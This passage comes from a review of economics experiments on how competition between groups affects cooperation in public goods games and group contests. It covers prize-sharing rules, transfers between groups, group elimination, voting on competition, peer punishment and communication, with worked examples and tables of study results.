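The increase is large, but part of it could come from the order of play, because everyone played the rounds without payments for rank first. Contributions often jump when an experiment restarts, as they did in the control groups in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016). They usually then decline again, but in Bogotá they kept rising, from 6.1 tokens in round 11 to 7.7 in round 20, which fits the new incentives much better than a restart effect.

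The two rankings had opposite effects. People who ranked low individually tended to contribute less in the next round, while members of low-ranked groups tended to contribute more. Within a group, the members who contribute most earn least, so people who rank low individually often learn that they have been more generous than their teammates. Members of a low-ranked group learn that their group has contributed too little. Böhm and Rockenbach observed the same pattern in Erfurt, where people also followed their own teammates and tried not to let their group fall behind.

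The reactions went in the same direction whether or not rank affected pay, but contributions were higher overall when it did. The payments also kept members of leading groups from contributing less, as they had before. Under competition, Cárdenas and Mantilla's estimates predict a small reduction only for people with a low individual rank in one of the top two groups, who were contributing more than their share to a group that was already winning.

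About eight of the 144 participants (5.6%) contributed less when rank affected pay. Three quarters of them said they preferred playing without competition, compared with a third of the other participants. With so few people, this is at most a hint that whether people like competition affects whether they give more under it.

All the games so far reward people for doing something extra. In *Between-group competition enhances cooperation in resource appropriation games*, Cárdenas, Gómez and Mantilla (2019) asked whether competition also encourages restraint. They had 276 undergraduates play in groups of four, each group sharing a resource comparable to a fishery or forest. Players could take units for private gain or cooperate by leaving them alone. The researchers ranked the groups in every round by total earnings, so a group could climb the ranking only if its members held back.

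Competition between groups increased cooperation here too. People took less, although one might expect a competitive setting to make them take more. This extends the effect of competition to a new kind of cooperation, but because the ranking rewarded the restraint of the group as a whole, the result doesn't separate the effect of rivalry from that of the reward.

### Weighing incentive against rivalry

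The Valencia experiment by Eckel and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of a comparison against that of a consequence within one design. They had 168 students play two blocks of ten rounds in groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.5. Students in the comparison condition knew from the start that after the first block they would learn whether their group's earnings were in the top two thirds or the bottom third. In another condition, the bottom third of groups also lost the right to play the second block, which the researchers call group extinction. Members of these groups stayed at their computers and received only their basic allowance each round.

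| Condition | Average contribution in the first block |
|---|---|
| Standard game | 35% |
| Groups learn their rank | 42% |
| Lowest-earning individuals drop out | 36% |
| Lowest-earning groups drop out | 92% |

Learning the group's rank made no statistically significant difference, while the threat of exclusion raised contributions to nearly the maximum. The threat had this effect only when exclusion depended on the group's earnings. When it depended on individual earnings, contributing made a player more likely to be excluded, and people gave no more than usual. *Human cooperation by lethal group competition* similarly reports that people invested in helping their group mates when the groups with the lowest earnings faced elimination, but not when groups were eliminated by chance.

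The weak effect of ranking in Valencia does not refute Böhm and Rockenbach. Their students saw the other group's average after every round and could react to it, whereas the students in Valencia learned their group's rank only once, after the first block. Participants probably have to see a comparison early and repeatedly for it to keep contributions from falling.

Jordan and colleagues suggest that even comparison alone could produce a threshold effect, if people expect to gain status or a good reputation by doing better than others. Their gold-star study gives this some support. But the explanation becomes hard to test if any satisfaction in beating another group counts as a prize, because the incentive would then be the same thing as rivalry. One could separate the two by repeating the Erfurt experiment, showing some groups a rival's average and others the same numbers without attributing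 them to a group. If contributions rose equally in both conditions, the effect in that experiment would not require a rival either.

For now, the evidence favours incentives as the main reason for the large increases in cooperation. The increases appear where a group's performance has consequences for its members, and in the online studies a non-competitive threshold worked as well as a contest. A rival may also add something beyond the payoffs, and the best evidence for this comes from the Erfurt comparison and from Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's 1994 experiment, although the 1994 difference between games did not reappear in Jena. Still, anyone who wants a group to cooperate more can often give it a goal instead of an opponent, which avoids the loss of goodwill towards outsiders that Jordan and colleagues measured.

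Incentives also help explain why contributions fell in Valencia once the threat was gone. In the second block, no group could lose its place, and the surviving groups' contributions fell from 85% to 28% over ten rounds. They still averaged 62%, compared with 25% in the standard game, but the lowest-earning groups were no longer there to pull the average down. By the final round, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant.

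## How the prize is awarded and shared

The organiser of a competition between groups has to decide how to divide the prize between the groups and how to divide each group's share among its members. Researchers use "proportional" for both, which can cause confusion. A prize is proportional *between* groups if a group that supplied 60% of all contributions receives 60% of the prize. It is proportional *within* the winning group if a member who supplied half of that group's contributions receives half of its prize. Dividing the prize between groups reduces the disadvantage of losing, because the losing groups still receive part of it. Dividing it by contribution within the winning group doesn't help the losers, but it makes free riding less attractive.

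### The same contributions under three rules

Take two groups of four in which each player has 20 units and the experimenter doubles the fund. In group A, two members give 20 units and two give 10, making 60. In group B, everyone gives 10, making 40. The organiser could use any of three rules:

- *Winner-take-all:* the group with the larger total receives a prize of 80 units.
- *Proportional:* the groups divide the same 80 units according to their totals, so A receives 48 and B receives 32.
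- *All-can-win:* there is no prize. Any group whose total is lower than another's loses 20% of its earnings, and groups that tie for first place lose nothing.

If members share any prize equally, they end with these amounts:

| Rule | A's members who gave 20 | A's members who gave 10 | B's members | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 30 | 40 | 30 | 260 |
| Winner-take-all | 50 | 60 | 30 | 340 |
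| Proportional | 42 | 52 | 38 | 340 |
| All-can-win | 30 | 40 | 24 | 236 |

The organiser pays for the extra 80 units under the two prize rules, while the penalty under the all-can-win rule costs the players 24 units.

Suppose instead that B's members each give 15 units, so the groups tie at 60. Under winner-take-all, with a tied prize split in half, each member of A loses 10 units. Under the proportional rule, each loses 2. Under the all-can-win rule, A's members lose nothing and B's members avoid their penalty. But if B's members each give 16, A falls into second place and loses a fifth of its earnings. The all-can-win rule therefore protects a group from a rival that ties with it, but not from one that overtakes it. It also gives B no reward for overtaking A, beyond what the fund itself pays.

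Under winner-take-all with equal sharing, A's members who gave 10 units still finish 10 units ahead of their teammates who gave 20. If A instead divides the prize by contribution, the members who gave 20 finish ahead, with 56.7 units compared with 53.3 for those who gave 10.

### Sharing within the winning group

In *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001) tested how much the rule for sharing a prize matters. Forty-eight students at the University of Arizona played 80 rounds in groups of four, which a computer reshuffled before every round. Each player had 50 tokens per round and a marginal return of 0.5. Sixteen students played without competition. The others competed in pairs of groups for a prize of 208 tokens, awarded by a lottery in which a group's chance of winning equalled its share of the two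 groups' total contributions. The winners shared the prize equally in one condition and in proportion to their contributions in the other.

To see what selfish players would do, suppose that all eight players in a pair of groups give *x* tokens. After the return from the fund, one more token costs the giver half a token. Under equal sharing it also raises the group's chance of winning by 1/(16*x*). Winning is worth 52 tokens to each member, so the gain is 3.25/*x*, which equals the cost when *x* is 6.5. If the winners divide the prize by contribution, a player can expect to receive

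208 × (group's total ÷ both groups' total) × (own contribution ÷ group's total).

The group's total cancels out, leaving the player's own share of everything the eight players contributed. One more token is now worth 22.75/*x*, and gain and cost balance at 45.5 tokens, seven times as many as under equal sharing. But under this rule the players are in effect competing for the prize as eight individuals, against their teammates as much as their opponents, so high contributions are not a sign of loyalty to the group.

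The students' contributions followed the predicted order. Without competition, contributions started at about half of the endowment and declined towards zero. When winners shared the prize equally, contributions also started at about half but levelled off at around 21 tokens, more than three times the prediction. The share of these players who gave nothing exceeded a fifth in only two of the 80 rounds. When winners divided the prize according to their contributions, players gave about 36 tokens at the start and contributions stayed high, so the gap between the two sharing rules widened with experience.

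The evidence is weaker than 80 rounds might suggest, because each condition had only one set of 16 people who kept meeting each other. An unusually generous or selfish set could have shifted the result for a whole condition. In practice, dividing a prize by contribution also requires someone to observe what each member gives, and an organiser who can do that could reward individuals directly without involving a rival group.

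In some alliances, members who contribute more end up with a smaller share. Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova (2019), in *Coopetition in group contest*, give the example of the electronics firms that developed the Blu-ray format together and then competed to sell players to the same customers. A firm could not use the resources it spent on winning the format war to win customers from its allies. In their experiment, which used a contest in which spending produces nothing, participants spent much less when larger contributors received smaller shares than when winners shared equally. They still spent something under the unequal rule, although spending nothing was best for each individual and for everyone together.

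### One winner or a divided prize

For a player who cares only about average earnings, a 60% chance of winning a prize is worth the same as 60% of the prize. Such players should therefore put in the same effort whether the whole prize is awarded by lottery or divided between groups. *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) compared the two rules online with groups of three that competed for 3,000 tokens over 20 rounds. Each player had 1,000 tokens per round and, as in the contest used by Kiss and colleagues, spending created no value.

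Groups spent similar amounts under the two prize rules, averaging 1,371 tokens per round when one group won everything and 1,466 when the groups divided the prize. Selfish players would have spent 250 per group under either rule. Sylwestrzak reports the difference of 95 tokens as statistically significant, but it appeared mainly in the first five rounds, and there were only eight pairs of groups under each rule.

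When the prize was divided, the average gap in spending between paired groups grew from 525 tokens in the first five rounds to 1,103 in the last five. Under winner-take-all, it grew from 517 to 584. These results do not show whether the rules would also perform alike if contributions were productive.

### Competitions that every group can win

Reuben and Tyran (2008), in *Everyone is a Winner*, tested an all-can-win rule with productive contributions. They ranked five groups after every round by total contributions and multiplied the members' earnings by a number that was 1 for first place and lower for the other places. Groups with equal totals shared a rank, so five equal groups would all come first. The 150 participants, in St. Gallen and Copenhagen, played ten rounds without competition and then ten with it, under one of three schedules of penalties:

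- *Steep:* the multipliers from first place to last were 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.
- *Half:* every group that did not come first lost half of its earnings.
- *Mild:* the multipliers were 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

Under the steep schedule, full contribution is stable in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.4. Everyone earns 32 units if all players contribute their 20. A single free rider would earn 44 before the penalty, but his group would drop from first place to last, leaving him with 8.8 units and each of his teammates with 4.8.

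Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. If nobody gives, all five groups tie for first place and everyone keeps 20 units. A player who then contributes one unit gets back only 0.4, because her group was already first. She also pushes the other four groups into second place, which costs each of their members 4 units. In a tie at any level in between, a player is likewise penalized for giving less and gets no bonus for giving more. Theory alone therefore does not determine whether the groups will end up contributing everything or nothing.

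In practice, most groups moved towards the top, as these averages per round show:

| Penalties | Contribution, before and during competition | Earnings, before and during competition | People who earned more with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 6.3 → 18.4 | 23.8 → 24.5 | 70% |
| Half | 8.8 → 17.4 | 24.4 → 24.0 | 56% |
| Mild | 10.0 → 13.7 | 25.0 → 24.7 | 49% |

One likely reason is that no other group can beat a group that contributes everything, so its members are safe from the penalty whatever the others do. In the last five rounds, an average of 3.9 of the five groups shared first place under the steep schedule, compared with 1.5 under the mild schedule. Full contribution was not stable under the mild schedule because a player could earn 32 units by free riding on two generous teammates but only 30 by joining them.

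All participants played the competitive rounds second, so a restart effect may explain some of the increase. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because contributions almost tripled and then did not decline.

Despite the extra contributions, average earnings did not change significantly under any schedule. Under the steep schedule, contributions of 18.4 units would have produced earnings of about 31 units without penalties. Players earned 24.5, so the penalties removed about nine tenths of the gain. Earnings were rising by the end, so a longer experiment might have shown a benefit. But under the two stronger schedules, the worst-performing groups' earnings fell from 21.8 to 14.2 units, while the best groups' rose from 27.0 to 30.4.

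### Making the trailing group pay

Guillen, Merrett and Slonim (2013), in *A new solution for the moral hazard problem in team production*, avoided that waste by giving what the trailing group loses to the leading group. Their rule resembles the transfer of Puurtinen and Mappes, but the payment is larger. For every unit by which one group's contributions exceed the other's, each member of the trailing group pays 0.75 units and each member of the leading group receives 0.75. With a marginal return of 0.5 from the fund, a contributor's own result is

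−1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25.

Contributing everything is therefore the best choice for a selfish player, whatever anyone else does. If everyone contributes everything, the groups tie and no money passes between them.

Guillen and colleagues had students in Sydney play ten rounds of the standard game and then ten rounds in new groups. Contributions rose from 35% to 81% in groups that moved to the transfer rule and fell from 55% to 51% in groups that continued with the standard game. Because the control groups contributed unusually large amounts at the start, the fairest comparison is between the changes, which differ by almost 50 percentage points in favor of the transfer rule.

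They also varied the size of the transfer. Average contributions were 84% when the total return to the contributor was 0.9, 89% when it was 1.1 and 96% when it was 1.75. Contributions did not jump at 1, the point above which a selfish player profits from contributing. An organiser can therefore get most of the benefit without removing all of the private cost of contributing.

Another variant helps show whether a rival matters apart from incentives. For each unit contributed, every group member received 0.25 from the fund and 0.25 from the transfer. The contributor therefore lost half a unit and the three teammates gained one and a half between them, exactly as in the standard game. But the fund paid out only what people had put in, and the other group lost one unit for each unit contributed, so contributions redistributed earnings without increasing the total. Contributions still rose from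 38% to 57%, while they fell from 41% to 35% in groups that kept playing the standard game and saw another group's total.

People gave more to a fund that created nothing than to one that doubled their money. Incentives within the group were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that a rival can raise contributions when the groups' results affect each other. It suggests a larger role for rivalry than the threshold experiments do.

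Merely seeing another group's total had no detectable effect in Sydney, unlike in Erfurt. The Sydney students played ten rounds before they saw the comparison and may already have settled into giving less, but nobody has tested that explanation.

The source of the prize also affected contributions. In one condition, the experimenters paid the leading group and took nothing from the trailing one. Members of the trailing group had little reason to contribute unless they could catch up, since each unit they contributed otherwise returned only 0.5 to them. By the last round, leading groups contributed 80% and trailing groups 23%, compared with 91% and 71% under the transfer rule.

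Guillen and colleagues note another advantage of a transfer that grows with the gap. If a team must reach a fixed target to earn a bonus, and one member's illness puts that target out of reach, the others have no reason to try. Under the transfer rule, every unit they contribute still reduces what they owe.

In *Competition, Cooperation, and Collective Choice*, Markussen, Reuben and Tyran (2012) used a fixed transfer instead. Three groups of three competed, and each member of the last group lost 10 points while each member of the first group gained 10. The middle group neither lost nor gained points. When the experimenters imposed this rule, average contributions were 23.1 of 30 points, compared with 13.3 without it. But four of the 18 groups earned less with competition than without, because the same groups tended to come last.

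### Removing the weakest groups

A group can also lose its place in the game, as the lowest-earning third did in the Valencia experiment of Eckel and colleagues. Removed players kept the same allowance as everyone else, 50 units per round. The surviving players contributed enough to earn an average of about 81. If they had stopped contributing, as selfish players would, they would have earned 50 and been no better off than the removed players.

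The removed groups missed that income and earned less than the about 62 units per round that people made at that stage of the standard game. Average earnings across everyone and both blocks were still about 28% higher than in the standard game, because people contributed so much while the threat lasted.

The next table compares the rules. The percentages are average contributions as a share of what players had. The experiments used different participants and stakes, so small differences between rows mean little.

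| Rule | Contributions | Combined earnings | Losing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner by lottery, equal shares (Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport) | 42% in the last 20 rounds | Higher, plus a prize from outside | Wins nothing but pays no penalty |
| One winner by lottery, shares by contribution (Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport) | About 72% at the start, then stable | Higher, plus a prize from outside | Wins nothing but pays no penalty |
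| Prize divided between groups, wasteful spending (Sylwestrzak) | 49%, against 46% with one winner | Lower with every token spent | Receives the smaller share |
| All can win, steep penalties (Reuben and Tyran) | 32% → 92% | About the same | Loses up to 80% of its earnings in a round |
| All can win, mild penalties (Reuben and Tyran) | 50% → 69% | About the same | Loses up to 20% of its earnings in a round |
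| Transfer that grows with the gap (Guillen and colleagues) | 35% → 81% | About a third higher | Pays the leading group but keeps contributing |
| Outside prize for the leading group (Guillen and colleagues) | 40% → 64% | Higher, plus a prize from outside | Pays nothing and largely stops contributing |
| Fixed transfer from last to first (Markussen and colleagues) | 44% → 77% | Higher | Loses 10 points per member in a round |
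| Lowest third removed (Eckel and colleagues) | 35% → 92% | About 28% higher | Keeps only its allowance afterwards |

### Whether people vote for competition

In most of these experiments, the experimenters imposed the rule. Markussen and colleagues also let people decide whether to have a rule. Their 171 participants, all first-year economics students in Copenhagen, played in organisations of three groups. Before each block of eight rounds, most organisations voted on whether to introduce the fixed transfer. Some decided by a simple majority of all nine members. In others, a majority in each group had to agree, so two people in one group could block the proposal.

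Organisations adopted competition in 96% of the majority votes but in only 48% of the votes in which each group had a veto. Individuals voted similarly under both rules, with 69% in favour under majority rule and 74% under the veto rule. A veto makes adoption harder even if opponents are scattered at random across the groups. If each person had a 74% chance of voting yes, all three groups would approve only about 58% of the time. The actual rate of 48% was lower, which fits the finding that members of losing groups were more likely to expect further losses and vote against competition.

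Voters also underestimated the increase in contributions from competition by about half, which made competition look worse than it was. They were too confident about their own group, with about twice as many expecting to win as to lose. Women were more likely than men to vote against competition even when they expected to benefit from it equally.

Markussen and colleagues emphasise the gains that organisations gave up when a single group blocked competition. But for groups that usually came last, voting against it could be in their own interest. Competition raised combined earnings, so the winning groups could have compensated them and still gained, but participants had no way to offer such a deal.

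## Group contests for a prize, with and without punishment inside the group

Most of the competitions in the previous section were meant to make groups produce more, but in a pure group contest, whatever the rivals spend on winning the prize is wasted. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) studied whether teams spend more on such contests than individuals do, and what happens when teammates can punish each other.

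Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that rivals spend trying to win it. Abbink and colleagues give an example from the United States, where the government once awarded mobile phone licences by lottery. By one estimate, applicants spent about $400 million applying for licences worth about $1 billion, so rent dissipation was about 40%.

### The lottery contest

The participants were undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, who played 20 rounds against the same opponents. Each player received 1,000 points per round, chose how many to spend on the contest and kept the rest. As in Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport's lottery, a side's chance of winning was its share of all spending, so a side that spent 300 points when the other spent 100 had a 75% chance. A lottery wheel on the screen picked the winner.

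Every member of the winning side received 1,000 points, including those who had spent nothing. A team of four therefore won 4,000 points in total, and adding a member would not have reduced anyone else's reward. This resembles a political struggle in which everyone on the winning side gets the outcome they wanted.

In each session, the contest was between two individuals, an individual and a team of four, or two teams of four. After each round, players saw each teammate's spending and the other side's total.

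To find out how much selfish players would spend, suppose that a player's own side spends *X* points in total and the other side spends *Y*. The player can expect to win

1,000 × *X* / (*X* + *Y*).

One more point spent by the player raises this amount by

1,000 × *Y* / (*X* + *Y*)².

Spending the point is worthwhile as long as the increase is larger than the 1 point spent. The player therefore stops when 1,000 × *Y* = (*X* + *Y*)². The players on the other side reason the same way, so both sides spend the same amount. Replacing *Y* with *X* gives 1,000 × *X* = 4 × *X*², so each side spends 250 points.

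The predicted total does not depend on the number of players on a side, so a team of four should spend 250 points, the same as an individual. Any division of that total among the members fits the prediction. Each could spend about 62 points, or one could spend all 250 while the others free ride.

Selfish players ignore what their spending is worth to their teammates. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose every member instead wants to maximise the team's combined earnings. Winning is then worth 4,000 points to each member instead of 1,000. Each team spends until 4,000 × *Y* = (*X* + *Y*)², which comes to 1,000 points. The odds are still even, because both teams have quadrupled their spending, but the eight players spend a total of 2,000 points instead of 500 on a prize that is still worth 4,000. When both teams are equally loyal, each player therefore earns an average of about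 188 points less per round than if everyone were selfish.

### What teams and individuals spent

Teams that faced other teams spent an average of 1,035 points per round, more than four times the amount predicted for selfish players. Individuals who faced individuals spent 498, about twice the prediction. Teams spent less with experience, averaging 642 points in the last five rounds.

The next table shows what these amounts mean for the players. The two columns on returns assume both teams spend the same amount, and the last row leaves out the cost of punishment itself.

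| Spending per team | Expected return to the spender from one more point | Expected return to the whole team | Average gain per player in a round | Share of the prize used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (selfish prediction) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 438 | 12.5% |
| 642 (last five rounds) | 0.39 | 1.56 | 340 | 32% |
| 1,000 (each team maximises its total) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 250 | 50% |
| 1,035 (average of all rounds) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 241 | 52% |
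| 1,530 (last five rounds with punishment) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 118 | 77% |

When both teams spend around 1,000 points, a player who spends one more point gets only a quarter of it back, but the team breaks even. So the average of 1,035 is close to what teams of completely loyal members would spend. This does not prove that the players were loyal, since confusion or a love of winning could produce the same average.

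Whether teams are more wasteful than individuals depends on the measure. Teams spent twice as much per side and exceeded the prediction for selfish players by more, but their prize was four times as large. Two individuals who spent 498 points each used up almost all of their 1,000-point prize, and each gained an average of 2 points per round from competing. Two teams used up about half of their prize.

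When an individual faced a team, the individual spent about as much as individuals did against each other, and the team spent about as much as teams did against each other. The extra spending therefore seems to have come from belonging to a team rather than from facing one.

If the team in these uneven contests spent 1,035 points and the other side spent 498, the team would have won about two thirds of the time, although the theory predicts even odds. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that large groups are at a disadvantage because their members are more tempted to free ride. But in *Behavior in Group Contests*, Sheremeta (2015) reviewed the experiments that varied group size and found that larger groups were more likely to win in all of them.

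### Adding punishment

In another set of sessions between teams of four, players could punish members of their own team after seeing what their teammates had spent. Each point a player paid to punish reduced the chosen teammate's earnings by 3 points. Players could not punish the other team.

Selfish players who think ahead would never punish. Punishing in the last round costs money and can no longer influence anyone, so nobody would do it. Everyone would then know that a threat in the second-to-last round was empty too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The prediction therefore stays at 250 points per team.

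Teammates who punish a player can recover the cost if the punishment changes what he does next. Suppose both teams are spending 1,530 points and one player cuts his spending by 100. His team's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 48.3%, which costs each member about 17 points on average, so he still comes out about 83 points ahead. His three teammates can wipe out that gain by spending a total of 28 points on punishment. If he then returns to his old level of spending, each of them gains about 17 points per round, and they recover the cost in one round.

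With punishment available, teams spent an average of 1,530 points per round in the last five rounds, compared with 642 without it. Including what players paid to punish and what they lost by being punished, Abbink and colleagues put total losses in those rounds at about 2,170 points per team per round, or 869% of the predicted level (896% over all rounds). Two teams together therefore lost about 4,350 points per round competing for a prize worth 4,000. The average player started each of those rounds with 1,000 points and finished with about 957.

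These figures also imply that punishment destroyed about 640 points per team per round, as much as teams without punishment spent on the contest.

When players could punish teammates, spending more than doubled, and the large differences between high and low spenders in the same team became much smaller. This suggests that punishment put pressure mainly on members who spent little. Abbink and colleagues had considered in advance that players might punish the biggest spenders instead. Spending reduces the two teams' combined earnings, so a player who cared about everyone had a reason to do this. If players had mainly punished this way, spending should have fallen.

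Such pressure may not require many punishers. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, ran six economic games with representative samples of 2,010 people in Britain and the United States and found that the most common strategy was never to punish. But if only 30% of people were willing to punish, a free rider with three randomly chosen teammates would have a 66% chance of facing at least one willing punisher.

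The evidence comes from only eight pairs of teams with punishment, eight pairs of teams without it, and 14 pairs of individuals. Each pair counts as a single observation because its members reacted to each other for 20 rounds. The difference between 642 and 1,530 points is large, but eight pairs are too few to show how much it would vary across populations.

### The same punishment with a productive fund

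People also punish free riders in ordinary public goods games, and contributions usually rise. The consequences differ because the contributions produce something. Suppose players pay 2 points to take 6 from a free rider, who then contributes 10 more points in every round. The punishment destroys 8 points. If the experimenter doubles the fund, the extra contribution creates 10 points per round, so the group recovers the loss at once. In a contest, the extra contribution destroys another 10 points in every round.

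Even in ordinary public-goods games, the costs of punishment sometimes exceed the gains from cooperation, according to *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, although groups are likely to benefit if members coordinate their punishment or play together for longer. In a contest, longer play makes groups worse off because each round of successful enforcement adds to their losses.

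*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* also points out that people punish violations of harmful norms, such as some norms of sexual purity. The rule that everyone must pay for the fight is less obviously harmful, because the harm appears only when one counts the other team's losses too. Members of a team can see the rule as ordinary fairness, since free riders do leave their teammates to carry the cost.

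Players in the Nottingham contest could punish only their teammates, which may also matter. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* reports a recent experiment with local and global funds in which players could punish anyone, and they punished members of their own group and of other groups to a similar degree. Nobody knows whether the Nottingham players, given that option, would have punished the other team to deter it or to retaliate.

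### Whether a rival makes people punish more

The Nottingham experiment had no condition in which a group without a rival could punish, so it does not show whether competition made people more willing to punish. Susanne Rebers and Ruud Koopmans tested this in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, using the intergroup prisoner's dilemma and the two single-group controls of Bornstein and Ben-Yossef. Dutch students played online in groups of six. Each had 2 euros to keep or contribute, and a contribution added 0.60 euros to every group member's earnings.

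Before adding punishment, they ran a pilot with 87 participants. In the intergroup game, 70% contributed, compared with 38% and 36% in the controls. This supports the 1994 result that did not reappear in Jena, although each condition had only about 30 people.

In the main experiment, 122 other participants made one decision about contributing and then one about punishing, with the same 3-to-1 ratio as in Nottingham. They spent an average of 0.39 euros on punishing non-contributors when there was a rival group and 0.17 euros in each control game. They spent 0.07 euros or less on punishing contributors in all three games. Contributors spent more on punishment than non-contributors (0.39 compared with 0.22 euros).

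Each non-contributor cost each teammate 0.60 euros in all three games, so greater damage from free riding can't explain why people punished more in the competition. As in other versions of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, contributions left the two groups poorer overall, so people punished those who had done the least damage to the two groups combined.

The evidence for this effect is not very strong. In the basic statistical model that allows for differences between groups, the p-value is 0.074, which Rebers and Koopmans accept because they had predicted the direction. The rival also seems to have affected punishment through players' expectations. For each extra cent that players expected their teammates to spend on punishment, they spent about 0.8 cents themselves with a rival and 0.5 cents without one. However, players reported these expectations afterwards, and some may have assumed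 that others had behaved as they had.

When punishment was possible, 53% contributed in the intergroup game and 40% and 43% in the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants made each decision only once, so nobody could respond to being punished. The experiment therefore shows how a rival affects willingness to punish, but not whether punishment makes a group stronger.

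### Whether punishment helps a group win

Some researchers think that conflict between groups explains why people punish free riders. Punishing a free rider is itself a contribution to a public good, because it helps the whole group but leaves the punisher worse off. Selfish members would therefore leave it to someone else. But if groups with more punishers defeated or outlasted other groups, the habit could still spread. Punishers also sacrifice less once punishment has worked, since a group with few free riders has few people to punish.

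*Costly punishment prevails in intergroup conflict* (Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen, 2011) tested whether punishment gives a group this kind of advantage by having groups that could punish compete against groups that could not. Members of groups with punishment did better than their rivals, and people became more willing to punish as the competition between groups grew tighter. Punishment also reduced differences in success between members of the same group. The paper contrasts these results with earlier experiments on isolated groups, where the costs of punishment often cancelled its benefits.

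This finding is compatible with the losses in Nottingham, because a group can do better than its rival and still do worse than it would have done without punishment. The table illustrates this with the Nottingham averages for the last five rounds. It shows how much an average member would gain or lose per round if teams kept their spending and punishment the same whatever kind of team they faced. The Nottingham experiment did not test this directly, since it never matched a team with punishment against a team without it.

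| | Other team cannot punish | Other team can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Own team cannot punish | 340 | 135 |
| Own team can punish | 161 | −43 |

A team with punishment would beat a team without it by 161 points to 135. Yet in both columns, a team would earn more if its members could not punish. If groups are rewarded for beating their neighbours, punishment could therefore spread even though it makes every group poorer. The assumption that teams don't adjust to their opponents is a simplification, but teams did spend about the same against individuals as against other teams, which gives it some support.

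Punishment would look more beneficial in a competition with a productive fund, where extra contributions create wealth as well as helping to beat the rival. Rebers and Koopmans acknowledge that the behaviour could have evolved through selection on individuals in small societies rather than through competition between groups, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

### Why people spend more than predicted

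Overspending is one of the most consistent results in contest research. Sheremeta found it in almost all the group contests he reviewed, with participants spending up to five times the predicted amount, and listed eleven papers that had replicated the result by 2015. Sylwestrzak also found it in online contests.

Individuals overspend too. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports a typical excess of 72% across 30 lottery contests between individuals. Some explanations for this apply equally to groups.

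People may simply enjoy winning. Sheremeta had the same participants compete once for money and once for nothing, and those who spent money to win the contest without a prize also spent more when there was one. The Nottingham figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could explain. Individuals would spend 498 points if winning were worth about 990 points to them on top of the 1,000 in cash. The selfish prediction does not depend on team size, so four teammates who enjoyed winning as much would also spend 498 points between them. This would account for about a third of the difference between the predicted 250 points and the actual average of 1,035.

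Loyalty to teammates could explain the rest if each member valued a teammate's winnings about 70% as much as their own. This is a lot for anonymous strangers, but people also give to their groups in ordinary public goods games, where there is no rival group. Group identity could strengthen this loyalty by making people think of the group's success as their own.

Mistakes could also explain some of the high spending. The predicted amount for a team member is about 62 points out of a possible 1,000, so a player who misunderstands the game can overspend by far more than they can underspend. Players who chose at random would average 500 points each, or 2,000 per team. Such mistakes could make teams look more competitive than individuals even if belonging to a team didn't change anyone's motives. Team spending fell from about 1,170 points in the first 15 rounds to 642 in the last five, which is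 consistent with learning. With punishment, a player who had learned that spending was unprofitable risked being punished for cutting back.

Sheremeta lists a wish to earn more than one's opponents and impulsiveness as two further explanations for overspending in contests between individuals. He thinks impulsiveness may be one of the most important factors, because people who did badly on a test of whether they check their first, intuitive answer tended to spend more.

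Hostility towards the other group has the weakest support. Sheremeta's 2015 review finds that most studies show generosity towards insiders, while a willingness to harm outsiders is less common. *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* (Mäs and Dijkstra, 2014) reports an experiment designed to detect a wish to harm the other group. It found no sign of one, although participants engaged heavily in the conflict, especially when they could talk to their own group. By contrast, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) attribute the conflict in a later experiment to parochial altruism.

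The amounts spent in Nottingham cannot settle this disagreement, because every point spent there both helped teammates and hurt opponents.

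## Communication inside groups and between them

Talking is a less expensive way than punishment to get teammates to contribute, and in ordinary public goods games it usually leaves everyone better off. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, tested whether talking still helps when the group has a rival and the money its members spend produces nothing. Participants were worse off when they talked to their teammates, but better off when they talked to their opponents.

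### A contest decided by the weakest member

Two groups of three students at Purdue University competed against each other for 30 rounds. Each player received 60 francs per round (laboratory money worth $2) and chose how much to spend on the contest. As in the Nottingham lottery, a group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' spending, and every member of the winning group received 60 francs. But only the lowest amount any member spent counted as the group's spending. If three teammates spent 20, 20 and 5 francs, their group's spending counted as 5, and the two who spent 20 each wasted 15.

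Under this rule, a player who spends less than his teammates weakens the whole group, including himself, so the problem is less free riding than guessing what teammates will spend. Any amount from 0 to 15 francs is an equilibrium if all six players choose it. Everyone is best off at zero, and no single player can change that outcome, because his spending has no effect while his teammates spend nothing.

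In eight pairs of groups, nobody could talk. In another eight, the members of each group had 60 seconds to chat among themselves before every round. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, added eight pairs in which only one group could chat. These are the averages per round, in francs, with gains counted on top of the 60 francs that everyone received:

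| Who could chat with teammates | Amount that counted | Spending per player | Expected gain per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 8.3 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| Both groups | 18.9 | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| One group: those who could chat | 13.6 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| One group: those who could not | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

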